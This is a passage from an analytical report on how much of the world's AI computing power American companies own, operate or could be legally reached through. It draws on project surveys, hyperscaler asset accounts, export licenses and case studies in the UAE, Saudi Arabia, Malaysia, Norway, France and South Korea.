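The government might use a CLOUD Act order to obtain a customer's files or account records, but the order doesn't authorize it to inspect a foreign data center, limit the size of a training run or shut off a customer's access to chips. For that, the government would need other powers, such as conditions in an export license or a new law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* draws on an earlier proposal in which operators would keep records of how customers use computing power, verify AI companies' commitments and enforce rules. The government could use its jurisdiction over operators to require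 these measures, but most of them would need new rules.

How useful that jurisdiction would be depends on what the operator can see and do. A cloud company knows which account is renting which chips, and it can close the account. A company like Equinix can usually see how much electricity a customer uses and could cut the power, but it doesn't manage the customer's machines. The study counts both kinds of company as American operators.

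The host country can also object. If its law forbids a disclosure that an American order requires, the company has to break one law or the other. The researchers expect that the United States will have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it has over data since the CLOUD Act. They add that a legal claim isn't the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

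### How far the reach extends

To estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could reach in this way, the study adds two terms. The first is the share located in the United States, for which it uses Synergy's 54%. The second is the share located elsewhere, 46%, multiplied by the fraction of foreign investment that American companies operate:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead of 48% raises the total from 76% to 80%. About 54 of the 76 percentage points come from data centers in the United States, so the total depends far more on Synergy's estimate than on the 775 projects.

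Synergy's figure includes ordinary computing, so Epoch AI's customs-based shares are a better starting point for AI chips. They place 72% in the United States and about 18% outside both the United States and China. If American companies operate all of the US share, none of the Chinese share and 56% of the rest, they operate 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or 82%, of the worldwide total. If they operate 81% of the rest, the figure is 87%. The 25-point uncertainty about their share of the rest therefore changes their worldwide share by only five points.

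Ownership data, which don't rely on investment figures, give a similar answer. Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) own about 78% of the world's AI computing power, counting their data centers in every country. An American reach of roughly 80% is therefore plausible, but that total is consistent with quite different divisions of the computing power outside the United States.

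For the foreign part itself, everything depends on whether the 775 projects are a fair sample, and there are several reasons for doubt.

**Dollars.** The study assumes that investment is proportional to computing power, but as with megawatts, the same amount can pay for ordinary servers or AI chips. Counting only AI projects helps, but the study classified projects as AI based on press reports, and a mixed project can qualify with a small share of AI chips. Bulk discounts probably matter less. If American companies paid 5% to 10% less than everyone else for the same equipment, their 56% of the dollars would buy about 57% to 59% of the computing power.

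The $360 billion includes projects that had not been built by 2024, and some may never be. The researchers found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of the projects. The rate was highest in Russia, at 36%, and was 30% in Malaysia and 25% in the Netherlands and France. These figures include only setbacks that the press reported. The study doesn't give separate operator shares for finished and planned projects, so we can't tell from its totals whether American companies have a larger share of finished projects than of planned ones.

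The researchers warn that their data on China are thin because some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects. In the sample, Chinese companies operate about 0% of AI value, which can't be right for a country with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Correcting for this could considerably lower the worldwide estimate of American companies' reach. Suppose China has 15% of the world's data center capacity, and American companies run none of it but half of the remaining capacity abroad. Their reach would then fall from 76% to 0.54 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 70%.

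This matters less for foreign deployments, which exclude mainland China by definition. But the sample probably misses Chinese companies elsewhere too. They account for 1% of the sample's total value outside China, while the Oxford census of cloud regions implies that they run about a fifth of the AI regions outside China and the United States.

The search question was about "sovereign" projects, so it could easily miss ordinary commercial data centers. When Amazon adds a building in Dublin to meet demand for its existing services, neither Amazon nor Ireland has much reason to call it sovereign. National supercomputers and government clouds fit the question exactly. The mix of projects is consistent with this concern, since public and public-private projects together outnumber private ones, while companies owned about 80% of the computing power on the list of known AI clusters. The search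 also used one question per country, so a small country with two projects got the same effort as a large one with hundreds.

The search also has an opposite bias, toward announcements such as a multibillion-dollar pledge by Microsoft, because the question names partnerships with large companies and search engines favor widely reported news. On balance, the search probably found too few ordinary American data centers, and the American share of what is actually running abroad may be higher than the sample suggests. American companies still account for most of the AI value in the sample, even though the search was designed to find sovereign projects.

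### What the hyperscalers own abroad

The project data give an estimate of the share of foreign computing power that American companies run, while company accounts show how much of those companies' property is abroad. Companies listed on American stock exchanges generally have to report their long-lived assets, such as buildings and servers, separately for home and abroad. Unlike announcements, these figures cover what a company has already bought or leased, and auditors check them every year.

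The table uses annual reports from Amazon (2026), Alphabet and Microsoft (2026). Meta's foreign figure comes from OpenCapital's *Rest of the world — Long-Lived Assets*, a financial data page, and its total comes from Meta's own breakdown of its property. Oracle's row has only a total.

| Company and date | In the US | Elsewhere | Share elsewhere | Growth elsewhere | Share of latest year's growth elsewhere |
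|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | $321.9 billion | $121.2 billion | 27% | 50% since 2023 | 30% |
| Alphabet, December 2025 | $195.3 billion | $66.5 billion | 25% | 46% since 2024 | 27% |
| Meta, December 2025 | at least $153 billion | $23.4 billion | at most 13% | 48% since 2022 | about 8% |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | $300.4 billion | $175.2 billion | 37% | 52% since 2024 | 32% |
| Oracle, November 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
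| *Oracle, total* | *$67.9 billion* | | | | |

Amazon's and Alphabet's figures include property and operating leases. Meta's foreign figure may also include leases, while its total doesn't, so its true foreign share could be below 13%. Microsoft's figures also include non-physical assets.

The companies' foreign property has grown quickly, but their American property has grown about as fast or faster, so these figures don't suggest a shift abroad. The foreign share of Amazon's property was 29% at the end of 2023 and 27% at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's foreign share fell from 38% to 37% between June 2024 and June 2026, and Alphabet's rose by less than one percentage point in 2025. Alphabet's American assets more than doubled, from $93.6 billion at the end of 2022 (OpenCapital, *United States — Total long-lived assets*) to $227.3 billion by March 2026. Meta's foreign assets grew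 by $7.6 billion in three years, while its total property grew by $55 billion in 2025 alone.

Oracle has grown the fastest. Finspry's *Oracle Balance Sheet Analysis* puts its property at $9.7 billion in 2022, and Oracle reported seven times as much by November 2025. Because Oracle leases its buildings and spends mostly on equipment, the value of its property should track its servers unusually closely, which makes a breakdown by country especially useful. Oracle doesn't track its assets by line of business (Oracle, 2026), so that breakdown isn't possible.

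At the end of 2025, about 24% of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta's combined property of this kind was outside the United States. Their foreign assets grew 39% during that year, from about $152 billion to $211 billion, and all of that growth came after the study of 775 projects had stopped collecting data.

The last column of the table may be the best guide to where AI chips are. Computing power has grown so quickly that most of it is recent, so the location of the property a company added last year should match the location of its AI chips more closely than that of everything it has built since the 1990s. By that measure, about 26% of the four companies' property growth was outside the United States. The figure is imperfect because it is net of depreciation, and because a weaker dollar raises the reported value of foreign property even if the company buys nothing.

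None of these accounts gives figures for individual foreign host countries. Ireland, Japan and Malaysia are all grouped in a single line. Microsoft separately lists any country with more than 10% of the total, and only the United States qualifies. Amazon likewise reports that no other country reaches 10%. Any one foreign country therefore accounts for at most about $44 billion of Amazon's total and about $48 billion of Microsoft's.

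### Microsoft's goodwill

Microsoft's foreign share is the highest in the table but also the hardest to interpret. The annual report gives $371.9 billion of long-lived assets, which is exactly the sum of four items that Microsoft (2026) lists for June 2025 in a quarterly report: $205.0 billion of property, $24.8 billion of operating leases, $119.5 billion of goodwill and $22.6 billion of other intangible assets. Goodwill is the part of an acquired company's price that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. When Microsoft bought a video game company, for instance, it recorded goodwill as well as the studios.

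Only $229.8 billion of Microsoft's long-lived assets was physical, and the annual report doesn't split the goodwill and other intangibles between the United States and other countries. Long-lived assets outside the United States totaled $141.8 billion. If all the goodwill and intangibles were American, 62% of Microsoft's physical property would be abroad. If they were all foreign, they would account for the whole foreign figure and leave nothing for data centers. Neither extreme is believable, but almost any split between them is consistent with the accounts.

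Looking at growth avoids much of this problem. Microsoft's goodwill hardly changed in the second half of 2025, while its property grew by $56 billion. So the increase in its long-lived assets over the year to June 2026 was probably almost all physical, and 32% of that increase was outside the United States.

Even that 32% may not reflect where the servers are. Microsoft classifies its assets by "the location of the controlling statutory company", meaning the legal entity. Servers in Sweden could therefore count as American if an American subsidiary controls them, and an Irish subsidiary's equipment in another country could count as Irish. Amazon and Alphabet describe their split in more plainly geographic terms.

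A company's foreign sales also don't show how much of its property is abroad, because a customer in Madrid can use a model that runs in Virginia. Microsoft earned 49% of its revenue from customers outside the United States in the year to June 2026, but a much smaller share of its new assets was abroad.

### Warehouses, offices and old servers

AI chips make up less than half of even physical property. Meta's servers and network equipment made up 42% of its property at original cost at the end of 2025. Amazon's made up 32%, with the rest in buildings, heavy equipment and other assets. Alphabet (2026) reports that servers and network equipment are about 60% of its "technical infrastructure", which works out to about 35% of all its property, including property not yet in service. These categories include every kind of server, so AI servers must make up a smaller share.

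Amazon is the clearest case because it also runs one of the world's largest retail businesses. Amazon's *Segment Information* divides the company's property among its North American stores, its international stores, its cloud division AWS and its corporate offices. AWS had $190.1 billion of the property, a little over half. The international stores had $30.6 billion, presumably almost all of it abroad and much of it in warehouses.

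Subtracting that from the $121.2 billion outside the United States leaves $90.6 billion, which includes all of AWS's foreign data centers, Amazon's leased property abroad, its warehouses in Canada and Mexico, and its foreign offices. At most, about 48% of AWS's property is abroad. The share could be far lower, since Amazon had about $86 billion of operating leases worldwide and doesn't say where they are. If most of the leases are for foreign warehouses, little of the $90.6 billion is left for data centers.

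A company's foreign share also depends on the age of its property. Accountants spread the cost of a building over several decades and the cost of a server over about five or six years. Suppose that six years ago a company spent $100 million on a building in Dublin and $100 million on servers for it. The building is still on the books at perhaps $85 million, and the servers are at zero or close to it. Foreign property from before the AI boom can therefore keep a company's foreign share high without including any modern AI chips.

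Google's own chips distort the comparison further. A TPUv7 costs Google roughly $5,200 per H100e, compared with at least $25,000 for an H100, so a dollar of TPUs on Alphabet's books represents almost five times as much computing power as a dollar of H100s. The accounts don't show where each type of chip is, but if Alphabet keeps its TPUs mainly in the United States and rents out Nvidia chips in many foreign regions, the foreign share of its computing power would be well below 25%.

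Property figures also include unfinished projects, so a half-built data center in Finland raises a company's foreign total long before anyone installs a chip there. At the end of 2025, Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress, Amazon had $71.7 billion, and Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service. None of the three companies breaks these amounts down by country.

Most of these problems make the foreign property figures overstate the share of AI chips abroad. The Oxford census also found that American regions generally had the better chips. If about a quarter of the hyperscalers' property is foreign, the foreign share of the AI chips they own is probably lower, though the accounts alone can't show by how much.

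### Capacity rented from neoclouds

Hyperscalers also use chips they don't own. The *Risk Factors* section of Alphabet's annual report describes "significant leasing arrangements with third party operators" to meet demand for AI computing. Meta (2026) counts payments to outside cloud companies among its infrastructure costs.

Whether this capacity appears in the property figures depends on the contract. If a company rents an identified set of servers and controls how they are used, American accounting rules generally treat the contract as a lease. The company then records an asset roughly equal to the present value of its future payments. Amazon and Alphabet include operating leases in their geographic totals. If the company instead buys computing time and the neocloud decides which machines to use, the contract is for a service, so the company records the payments as an ordinary expense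 and no property on its books.

Even a lease appears on a company's balance sheet only once it starts. In March 2026, Meta had signed $182.9 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, more than the $176.4 billion value of all the property it owned a few months earlier. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the first is a total of future payments and the second is the depreciated value of existing assets, and the leases can cover buildings as well as computers. But a company with commitments that large could control far more computing power in a few years than its current property suggests.

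A count that leaves out rented capacity can show who owns the chips, but not who controls them. The study of 775 projects, by contrast, could record a rack that Microsoft rents from a European neocloud as American-run, because the study counts any company that provides the cloud service as an operator.

Renting chips from neoclouds doesn't necessarily raise the share of a hyperscaler's chips that are abroad, since neoclouds also build in the United States, as Nebius did in New Jersey. If a hyperscaler owns a million chips, 250,000 of them abroad, and rents 100,000 more in New Jersey and 20,000 in Norway, it controls 270,000 chips abroad, but the foreign share of its owned and rented chips falls from 25% to 24%.

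## Host countries where the two kinds of buyer mix

The hyperscalers' accounts combine all foreign countries into one figure, so they can't show whose chips are in Abu Dhabi or Johor. Records of individual projects sometimes can, because companies name their partners and governments announce export licenses with chip counts. The Gulf has the best such records, since advanced chips going there long needed an American license.

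### How the Emirates' quota was to be split

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates were negotiating how many advanced chips the Emirates could import. According to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025), a preliminary agreement allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, would get 20%, or 100,000 chips a year. American companies that might build data centers in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would split the other 400,000.

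*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, Bloomberg, 2025) describes the same division and reports that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, around four times what the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed it. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, 100,000 chips a year would come to 750,000 H100e after three years and 1.5 million after six. To reach Bloomberg's range, G42 would therefore need either a long agreement or stronger chips in the later years.

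All 500,000 chips a year would count as Emirati in a ranking by host country, but four-fifths of them would count as American in a ranking by owner. However, both reports described a draft, and the quota is only the maximum number of chips that could be bought.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the first licenses under the agreement covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips for American companies to operate in the Emirates, and none for G42. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. If we count each GB300 as one B300 chip, that is about 88,000 H100e per company. For G42, 35,000 chips is about a third of what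 the draft quota would have given it each year.

### Microsoft's own chips in the Emirates

Microsoft has published the most useful figures for any hyperscaler in the Gulf. In November 2025, it reported that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the United Arab Emirates, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s licensed under the Biden administration. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of GB300s.

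These numbers look large because they are counted in A100s, an older and slower chip. The A100 has a peak speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against about 1,979 trillion for the H100, so one A100 is worth about 0.32 H100e. If Microsoft compared its chips in the same way, it had about 6,800 H100e in the Emirates and permission to ship about 19,000 more. The 60,400 "A100s" it had permission to ship would then be about 7,500 actual GB300 chips.

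Even at $68,000 each, those 7,500 chips would cost only about $0.5 billion. If the American licenses covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, other companies must have received permission for far more than Microsoft did.

| Deployment in the Emirates | Disclosed amount | Approximate H100e | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, earlier licenses | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 | In the country by November 2025 |
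| Microsoft, September 2025 licenses | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 | Approved |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | More than 4,000 Blackwell chips | 10,000 | Operational |
| G42, November 2025 license | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 88,000 | Approved |

Adding up the table would give G42 over 70% of the computing power, almost the reverse of the draft quota. G42's share comes out that high because its license is public in full while most of the American ones aren't, and because the table counts approved chips together with installed ones. The rows with chips known to be in the country add up to only about 17,000 H100e. The true total must be higher, since Amazon also runs data centers there and some of the approved chips have probably arrived, but it is still far below the 23.1 million H100e that TRG Datacenters attributed to the Emirates.

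Microsoft's capital spending in the Emirates would be a poor basis for estimating how many AI chips it has there. By the end of 2025, it expected to have spent $4.6 billion in capital on AI and cloud data centers in the country. At $25,000 to $32,000 per H100e, the computing power covered by its earlier licenses would cost about $170 million to $220 million. Adding all the newer GB300s at $68,000 each brings the cost of the chips to about 16% of the $4.6 billion. The rest must have gone to buildings, power, networking and ordinary servers, or to projects still under way.

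Microsoft owns and operates these chips, so counts by owner and by operator both classify them as hyperscaler chips. Microsoft uses them to run its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers for consumers, businesses and public bodies in the Emirates. It serves some of those organizations jointly with G42, in which it holds a $1.5 billion stake. A count by user would therefore attribute part of Microsoft's capacity to the Emirati government, though nobody outside Microsoft could say how much.

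### When G42 becomes an American company

The licensing system that produced these numbers changed on July 10, 2026, when the Commerce Department gave the Emirati government and a list of approved companies license-free access to advanced chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among the approved companies, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI. Apple and xAI aren't hyperscalers as defined here, so "American companies" in the Emirates is a broader group than column A of the ownership grid.

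The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) approves government agencies, but government-owned corporations need their own approval. G42 is therefore a commercial buyer for export purposes, although almost any list of sovereign AI projects would include it.

The rule also gives the two approved Emirati AI companies until April 6, 2027 to "become U.S. companies". If they don't, they have to apply to keep their status. Suppose G42 meets the deadline by moving its legal headquarters to the United States. Any analyst who sorts owners by headquarters would then have to reclassify all of G42's chips from foreign to American, even though no servers had moved and control of the company might not have changed. Sorting by ultimate shareholder would still count the chips as sovereign-owned. I expect datasets to differ more over this classification than over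 the number of chips.

License-free shipments will also produce fewer announcements like the one in November 2025, so the public count for the Emirates may get worse just as the large deliveries begin.

### Stargate UAE

The largest project in the UAE can't be assigned to only one kind of buyer. In May 2025, the UAE and US governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a site that G42 builds and American companies help operate, with computing resources "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". G42 is developing Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster at the center of the campus, with American partners including Nvidia (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). OpenAI is the main intended user.

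An Emirati company owns the buildings, but the operators and users will mostly be American. It is less clear who will own the chips. G42 could buy them and rent them out, and they would then count against its fifth of the draft quota. Or an American company could install its own chips in G42's buildings, and those would count against the other four-fifths. In either case, the data center would look the same in satellite images and OpenAI would be the user.

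Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, a G42 company, has finished two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts. They are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling. With as many chips per megawatt as Firmus's Melbourne site, the two buildings could hold about 90,000 B300s, or roughly 227,000 H100e. The 35,000 chips in G42's 2025 license would use less than 80 of the 200 megawatts, so the remaining chips would have to come from American owners or from purchases under the new license-free rule.

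None of that is installed capacity yet. Epoch AI still listed no operating chips there in late November, and a finished building doesn't show that chips have been installed.

The plan for the later buildings may also have changed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report, based on six unnamed people, that the Emirates is replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them possibly underground. Iran's armed forces had published a video in April that named Stargate as a target. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. If it goes ahead, researchers will find it harder to spot the data centers in satellite images, since small and buried sites have less visible cooling equipment.

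The war has also left some installed chips out of use. In September, services were still disrupted at the two Amazon data centers in the Emirates that Iran had damaged in March. A count of chips by owner and Amazon's property accounts could both still include servers there that no customer can use.

### A government cloud that Oracle runs

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is much smaller than Stargate UAE, but CNAS lists it as operational. It is meant for government departments and regulated industries whose data has to stay in the emirate.

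CNAS counts a government department as the owner, but it also describes the machines as an Oracle supercluster in Oracle's Abu Dhabi cloud region, built on infrastructure from G42. The department could own the program but buy the computing as a service, in which case Oracle owns and operates the servers and the government only uses them. If the department bought the servers, the government is both owner and user, and Oracle is the operator.

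The distinction also affects Oracle's accounts, which count servers as property if Oracle owns them but not if it only manages them for a client. The Oxford census leaves out Oracle, so it would miss the project in either case.

### Saudi Arabia's chips and their American customers

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, backs Humain, which was founded in May 2025. Humain is as clear an example of a sovereign owner as any in the Gulf, but much of what it plans to build is for foreign customers.

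In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with work to start in the last quarter of 2026 and large-scale deployment from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. If the chips are spread evenly, that customer would use about 16,000 of the 27,000. Classifying chips by owner would count the whole project as sovereign, even though about 60% of its capacity is for the American customer.

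On the same day, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported another foreign customer. Nebius is a Dutch neocloud that rents chips to others, so it may not be the final user. The word "customer" also doesn't specify what Nebius is renting. If it leases space and power for its own chips, then a neocloud owns the chips and Humain is only the landlord. If it rents Humain's chips and resells the computing time, they are sovereign chips that a neocloud operates.

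Humain's other partnerships are also hard to classify. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center for xAI in partnership with Humain. According to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026), Amazon's own cloud project in Saudi Arabia was due to launch in 2026. It would count as a hyperscaler project if Amazon owns the servers, but Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Amazon among Humain's partners. Someone searching press reports for sovereign projects might well find both the xAI and Amazon projects under Humain's name.

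Saudi announcements have far exceeded approvals. Snow, in *The myth of AI independence*, reports preliminary approval for 18,000 Nvidia chips in May 2025. On November 19 that year, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000. Hours later the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000, about 6% of that number. The 27,000 chips announced in October 2026 would fit within that limit if they are no more powerful than GB300s. They may be more powerful, since the planned 84 megawatts works out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, compared with 2.2 at the Melbourne site, but that total could also include power for cooling.

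TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that systems with AMD's MI355X chips are running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers there and abroad. This is company news rather than an outside inspection, and it doesn't establish how much computing power is involved. Any count based only on Nvidia's sales would miss these chips.

Humain's borrowing shows how investment can mislead as a measure of computing power. In November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to $667 million together, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that one loan, of up to $293 million, is for GPUs, covering about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, is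 for substations and power lines for as much as 1 gigawatt of future capacity. Converting all $667 million into chips would overstate the GPUs the loans pay for by a factor of more than two, and counting the full gigawatt would overstate them by a factor of 40.

Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 adds some doubt about the schedule. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Fortune that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and make fewer splashy announcements. Fewer announcements would not make chips much harder to count.

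### Malaysia's tenants

Malaysia has far fewer published chip counts than the Gulf, partly because, before the new export rules of November 2026, a Malaysian or American company could bring chips to Johor without a license and without any government announcing how many. According to the Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department had been enforcing its worldwide license requirement for advanced chips only in certain groups of countries, which did not include Malaysia, and for companies with headquarters or a parent in places such as China.

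A Chinese company in the same town, by contrast, needed a license to buy the chips, even for use in Malaysia, but could rent them from someone else. This gives Chinese users a strong reason to be tenants or cloud customers rather than owners, which would keep them out of ownership data.

A co-location building in Johor could have three tenants: an American cloud company that serves customers across Southeast Asia, another American company that rents its machines to a Chinese company, as Oracle does to ByteDance, and a Malaysian cloud company. A count by site owner would attribute all the chips to the landlord. A count by chip owner or by operator would classify two tenants as American and one as Malaysian. A count by user would attribute the second American company's chips to China, while the Malaysian company's chips could be attributed to almost any country, depending on who rents them.

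YTL AI Cloud is an example of the local kind. Nvidia has named it among the regional neoclouds through which it makes sovereign sales, but YTL is a private company. It belongs in column B or column C, depending on how much government support the classification requires.

Customs records would count all three tenants' chips as Malaysian imports, along with servers that later leave the country and those involved in the unexplained gap in Malaysia's trade with China. The Oxford census would probably show the first tenant if it were Amazon, Microsoft or Google, but it would miss Oracle and the Malaysian company. Richardson and colleagues' survey of foreign projects would record Oracle as an American operator, but their method isn't designed to identify ByteDance as Oracle's customer.

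The size of an investment alone can't distinguish the two kinds of buyer, as two of Malaysia's neighbors show. Snow reports that Indonesia's second-largest telephone company plans to expand its AI server capacity 25-fold by 2028, at a cost of about $5 billion, and that Amazon is investing $5 billion in Thailand. A local company would own the capacity in Indonesia, while a hyperscaler would own it in Thailand. Indonesia's plan also depends on American cloud partners, so the operator there may not be purely local.

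### A Norwegian building and French public machines

CoreWeave's building in southern Norway, with an estimated 50,800 H100e, is an example of private cloud capacity in Europe. The landlord owns the building, CoreWeave owns and runs the chips, and OpenAI may be the user. None of the three is a hyperscaler, but if OpenAI does use the site, it is American by every test except its location and its landlord.

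France's Adastra2 is under national control. CNAS reports that GENCI, the national agency for scientific computing, owns the machine, which extends a public supercomputer in Montpellier. CINES, a public computing center, hosts and runs it. Academic and industrial researchers get time on it through a national allocation system. American companies supplied the hardware but don't operate it.

It also has only 112 chips, all AMD MI300As. Each is about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the machine is equivalent to about 110 H100e. CoreWeave's building has roughly 450 times as much computing power. At $25,000 per H100e, the machine's $26.5 million budget would buy more than 1,000, but much of the money for a scientific supercomputer goes to other things, including high-precision arithmetic that H100e doesn't measure.

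Larger public systems in Europe still have far less computing power than CoreWeave's building. Finland's LUMI has over a hundred times as many chips as Adastra2, but they are an older model with about a fifth of the H100's 8-bit speed. LUMI's total is about 2,300 H100e, less than a twentieth of the estimate for CoreWeave's building. A list that counted each of these three sites once would show twice as many public owners as private ones.

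More European public capacity is coming, but it is hard to count. Spain's 1HealthAI project has a $97.1 million budget and plans for a dedicated supercomputer, but CNAS lists it as in development, with no chips specified. The French AI developer Mistral is working with Nvidia to build what France calls Europe's largest AI data campus. If Mistral buys the chips and trains its own models on them, it will be their owner, operator and user. The campus would then be a national champion's data center, but it would count as sovereign under CNAS's test only if it had material public investment.

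Europe also has a growing market for "sovereign cloud" services, a hybrid product that Amazon and Microsoft sell and governments can use in place of their own data centers. These services have local infrastructure and tighter controls on data. The "sovereign" label describes what customers want, but American companies still own and operate the chips. Snow reports that when French legislators asked, Microsoft couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data wouldn't go to the United States without French approval.

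### Subsidized purchases in Asia

Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that CNAS could find, and ten countries account for about 90%. Japan's share includes the METI Cloud Program, through which the economy ministry (METI) helps domestic cloud companies pay for computing capacity. As a result, neoclouds and telephone companies own chips that the government partly financed for a sovereign purpose.

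India has a similar division of labor. Its government subsidizes researchers and startups that rent chips from private Indian providers, and Nvidia counts the Indian neoclouds Yotta and Neysa among its sovereign customers. Google is also investing $15 billion in the country. That sum is hard to compare with a count of subsidized GPUs, partly because Google can install its own TPUs, which give it almost five times as much computing power per dollar as H100s.

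South Korea offers a more helpful example, a subsidized project with an actual chip count. SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model over about 73 days on its own Nvidia H200s, starting with 1,024 and expanding to 1,536. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the expanded cluster equaled about 1,500 H100e. SK Telecom also led the Korean consortium that used the chips, so classifying them by user instead of owner changes only how public the project looks.

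### How each method sorts the cases

Customs records treat all of these chips alike, as imports of the host country. The other methods separate them, but not consistently.

| Case | Sales and ownership data | Oxford census of cloud regions | Survey by operator | Hyperscalers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the Emirates | Hyperscaler | American, if the region rents out AI chips | American | In Microsoft's foreign total |
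| Abu Dhabi government cloud | Depends on who bought the servers | Omitted | American | Oracle gives no split by country |
| Stargate UAE | Depends on who buys the chips | Omitted | Mostly American | Included only if a hyperscaler owns or leases capacity |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | Sovereign | Omitted | Probably domestic | Included only if a hyperscaler leases capacity |
| CoreWeave in Norway | Neocloud | Omitted | American | Included only if a hyperscaler leases capacity |
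| Adastra2 | "Everyone else" | Omitted | Domestic | Omitted |

The census captures only Microsoft's chips. The operator survey covers every row, but it groups CoreWeave and Oracle together as American.

The classification below uses the best available answer for each role. "Installed" chips are those that a company or outside researcher has reported or estimated to be at the site, excluding chips that are only approved or planned.

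| Case | Site owner | Chip owner | Operator | User | Installed H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the Emirates | Microsoft or a landlord | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Mixed, largely local | At least 6,800 |
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | G42 and Oracle infrastructure | Sovereign, unless Oracle kept title | Hyperscaler | Sovereign | About 10,000 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | G42 or American companies | American companies with G42 | Mainly OpenAI | None listed in November 2026 |
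| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Sovereign | Probably Humain | Partly American | AMD systems live, number unclear |
| Oracle for ByteDance, outside China | Unclear | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Chinese | Unclear |
| YTL AI Cloud, Malaysia | Probably YTL | Neocloud or sovereign | YTL | Unclear | Unclear |
| CoreWeave in Norway | Landlord | Neocloud | Neocloud | Possibly OpenAI | About 50,800 |
| Adastra2, France | Public | Sovereign | Sovereign | Researchers in France | About 110 |
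| SK Telecom, South Korea | Unclear | Private, in a sovereign program | SK Telecom | Korean consortium | About 1,500 |

If chips are classified by operator instead of owner, the Abu Dhabi government cloud changes from sovereign to hyperscaler. So would any part of Stargate UAE where G42 buys the chips and Oracle or another American cloud company runs them. If chips are classified by user, the Abu Dhabi cloud is sovereign again, Stargate UAE and most of Humain's planned Nvidia capacity are assigned to American customers, and Oracle's ByteDance capacity is assigned to a Chinese one. Microsoft's chips in the Emirates count as hyperscaler by both owner and operator, but classifying by user assigns some of them to local users.

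The French and Korean machines count as national under all three criteria, but together they have only about 1,600 H100e. Stargate UAE, which is projected to have 2 million, could change category each time the criterion changes.

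## What the totals imply about foreign deployments

Individual projects show who owns particular chips, but they cover too little of the world to give a total. Epoch AI's worldwide figures cover nearly everything but list owners and locations separately. We calculated the combinations below ourselves.

Epoch AI puts 72% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. It also estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. One percent of that total was about 200,000 H100e, so the 18% outside the United States and China was about 3.6 million H100e.

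These totals allow two opposite answers.

| Points of world computing power | United States | China | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: hyperscalers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Case 1: all other owners | 1 | 10 | 18 | 29 |
| Case 2: hyperscalers | 53 | 0 | 18 | 71 |
| Case 2: all other owners | 19 | 10 | 0 | 29 |

In the first case hyperscalers own none of the foreign chips, and in the second they own all of them. Both cases have the same row and column totals, so we can't work out how many of the foreign chips hyperscalers own from more precise totals. We also need some information about individual cells.

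### American owners that aren't hyperscalers

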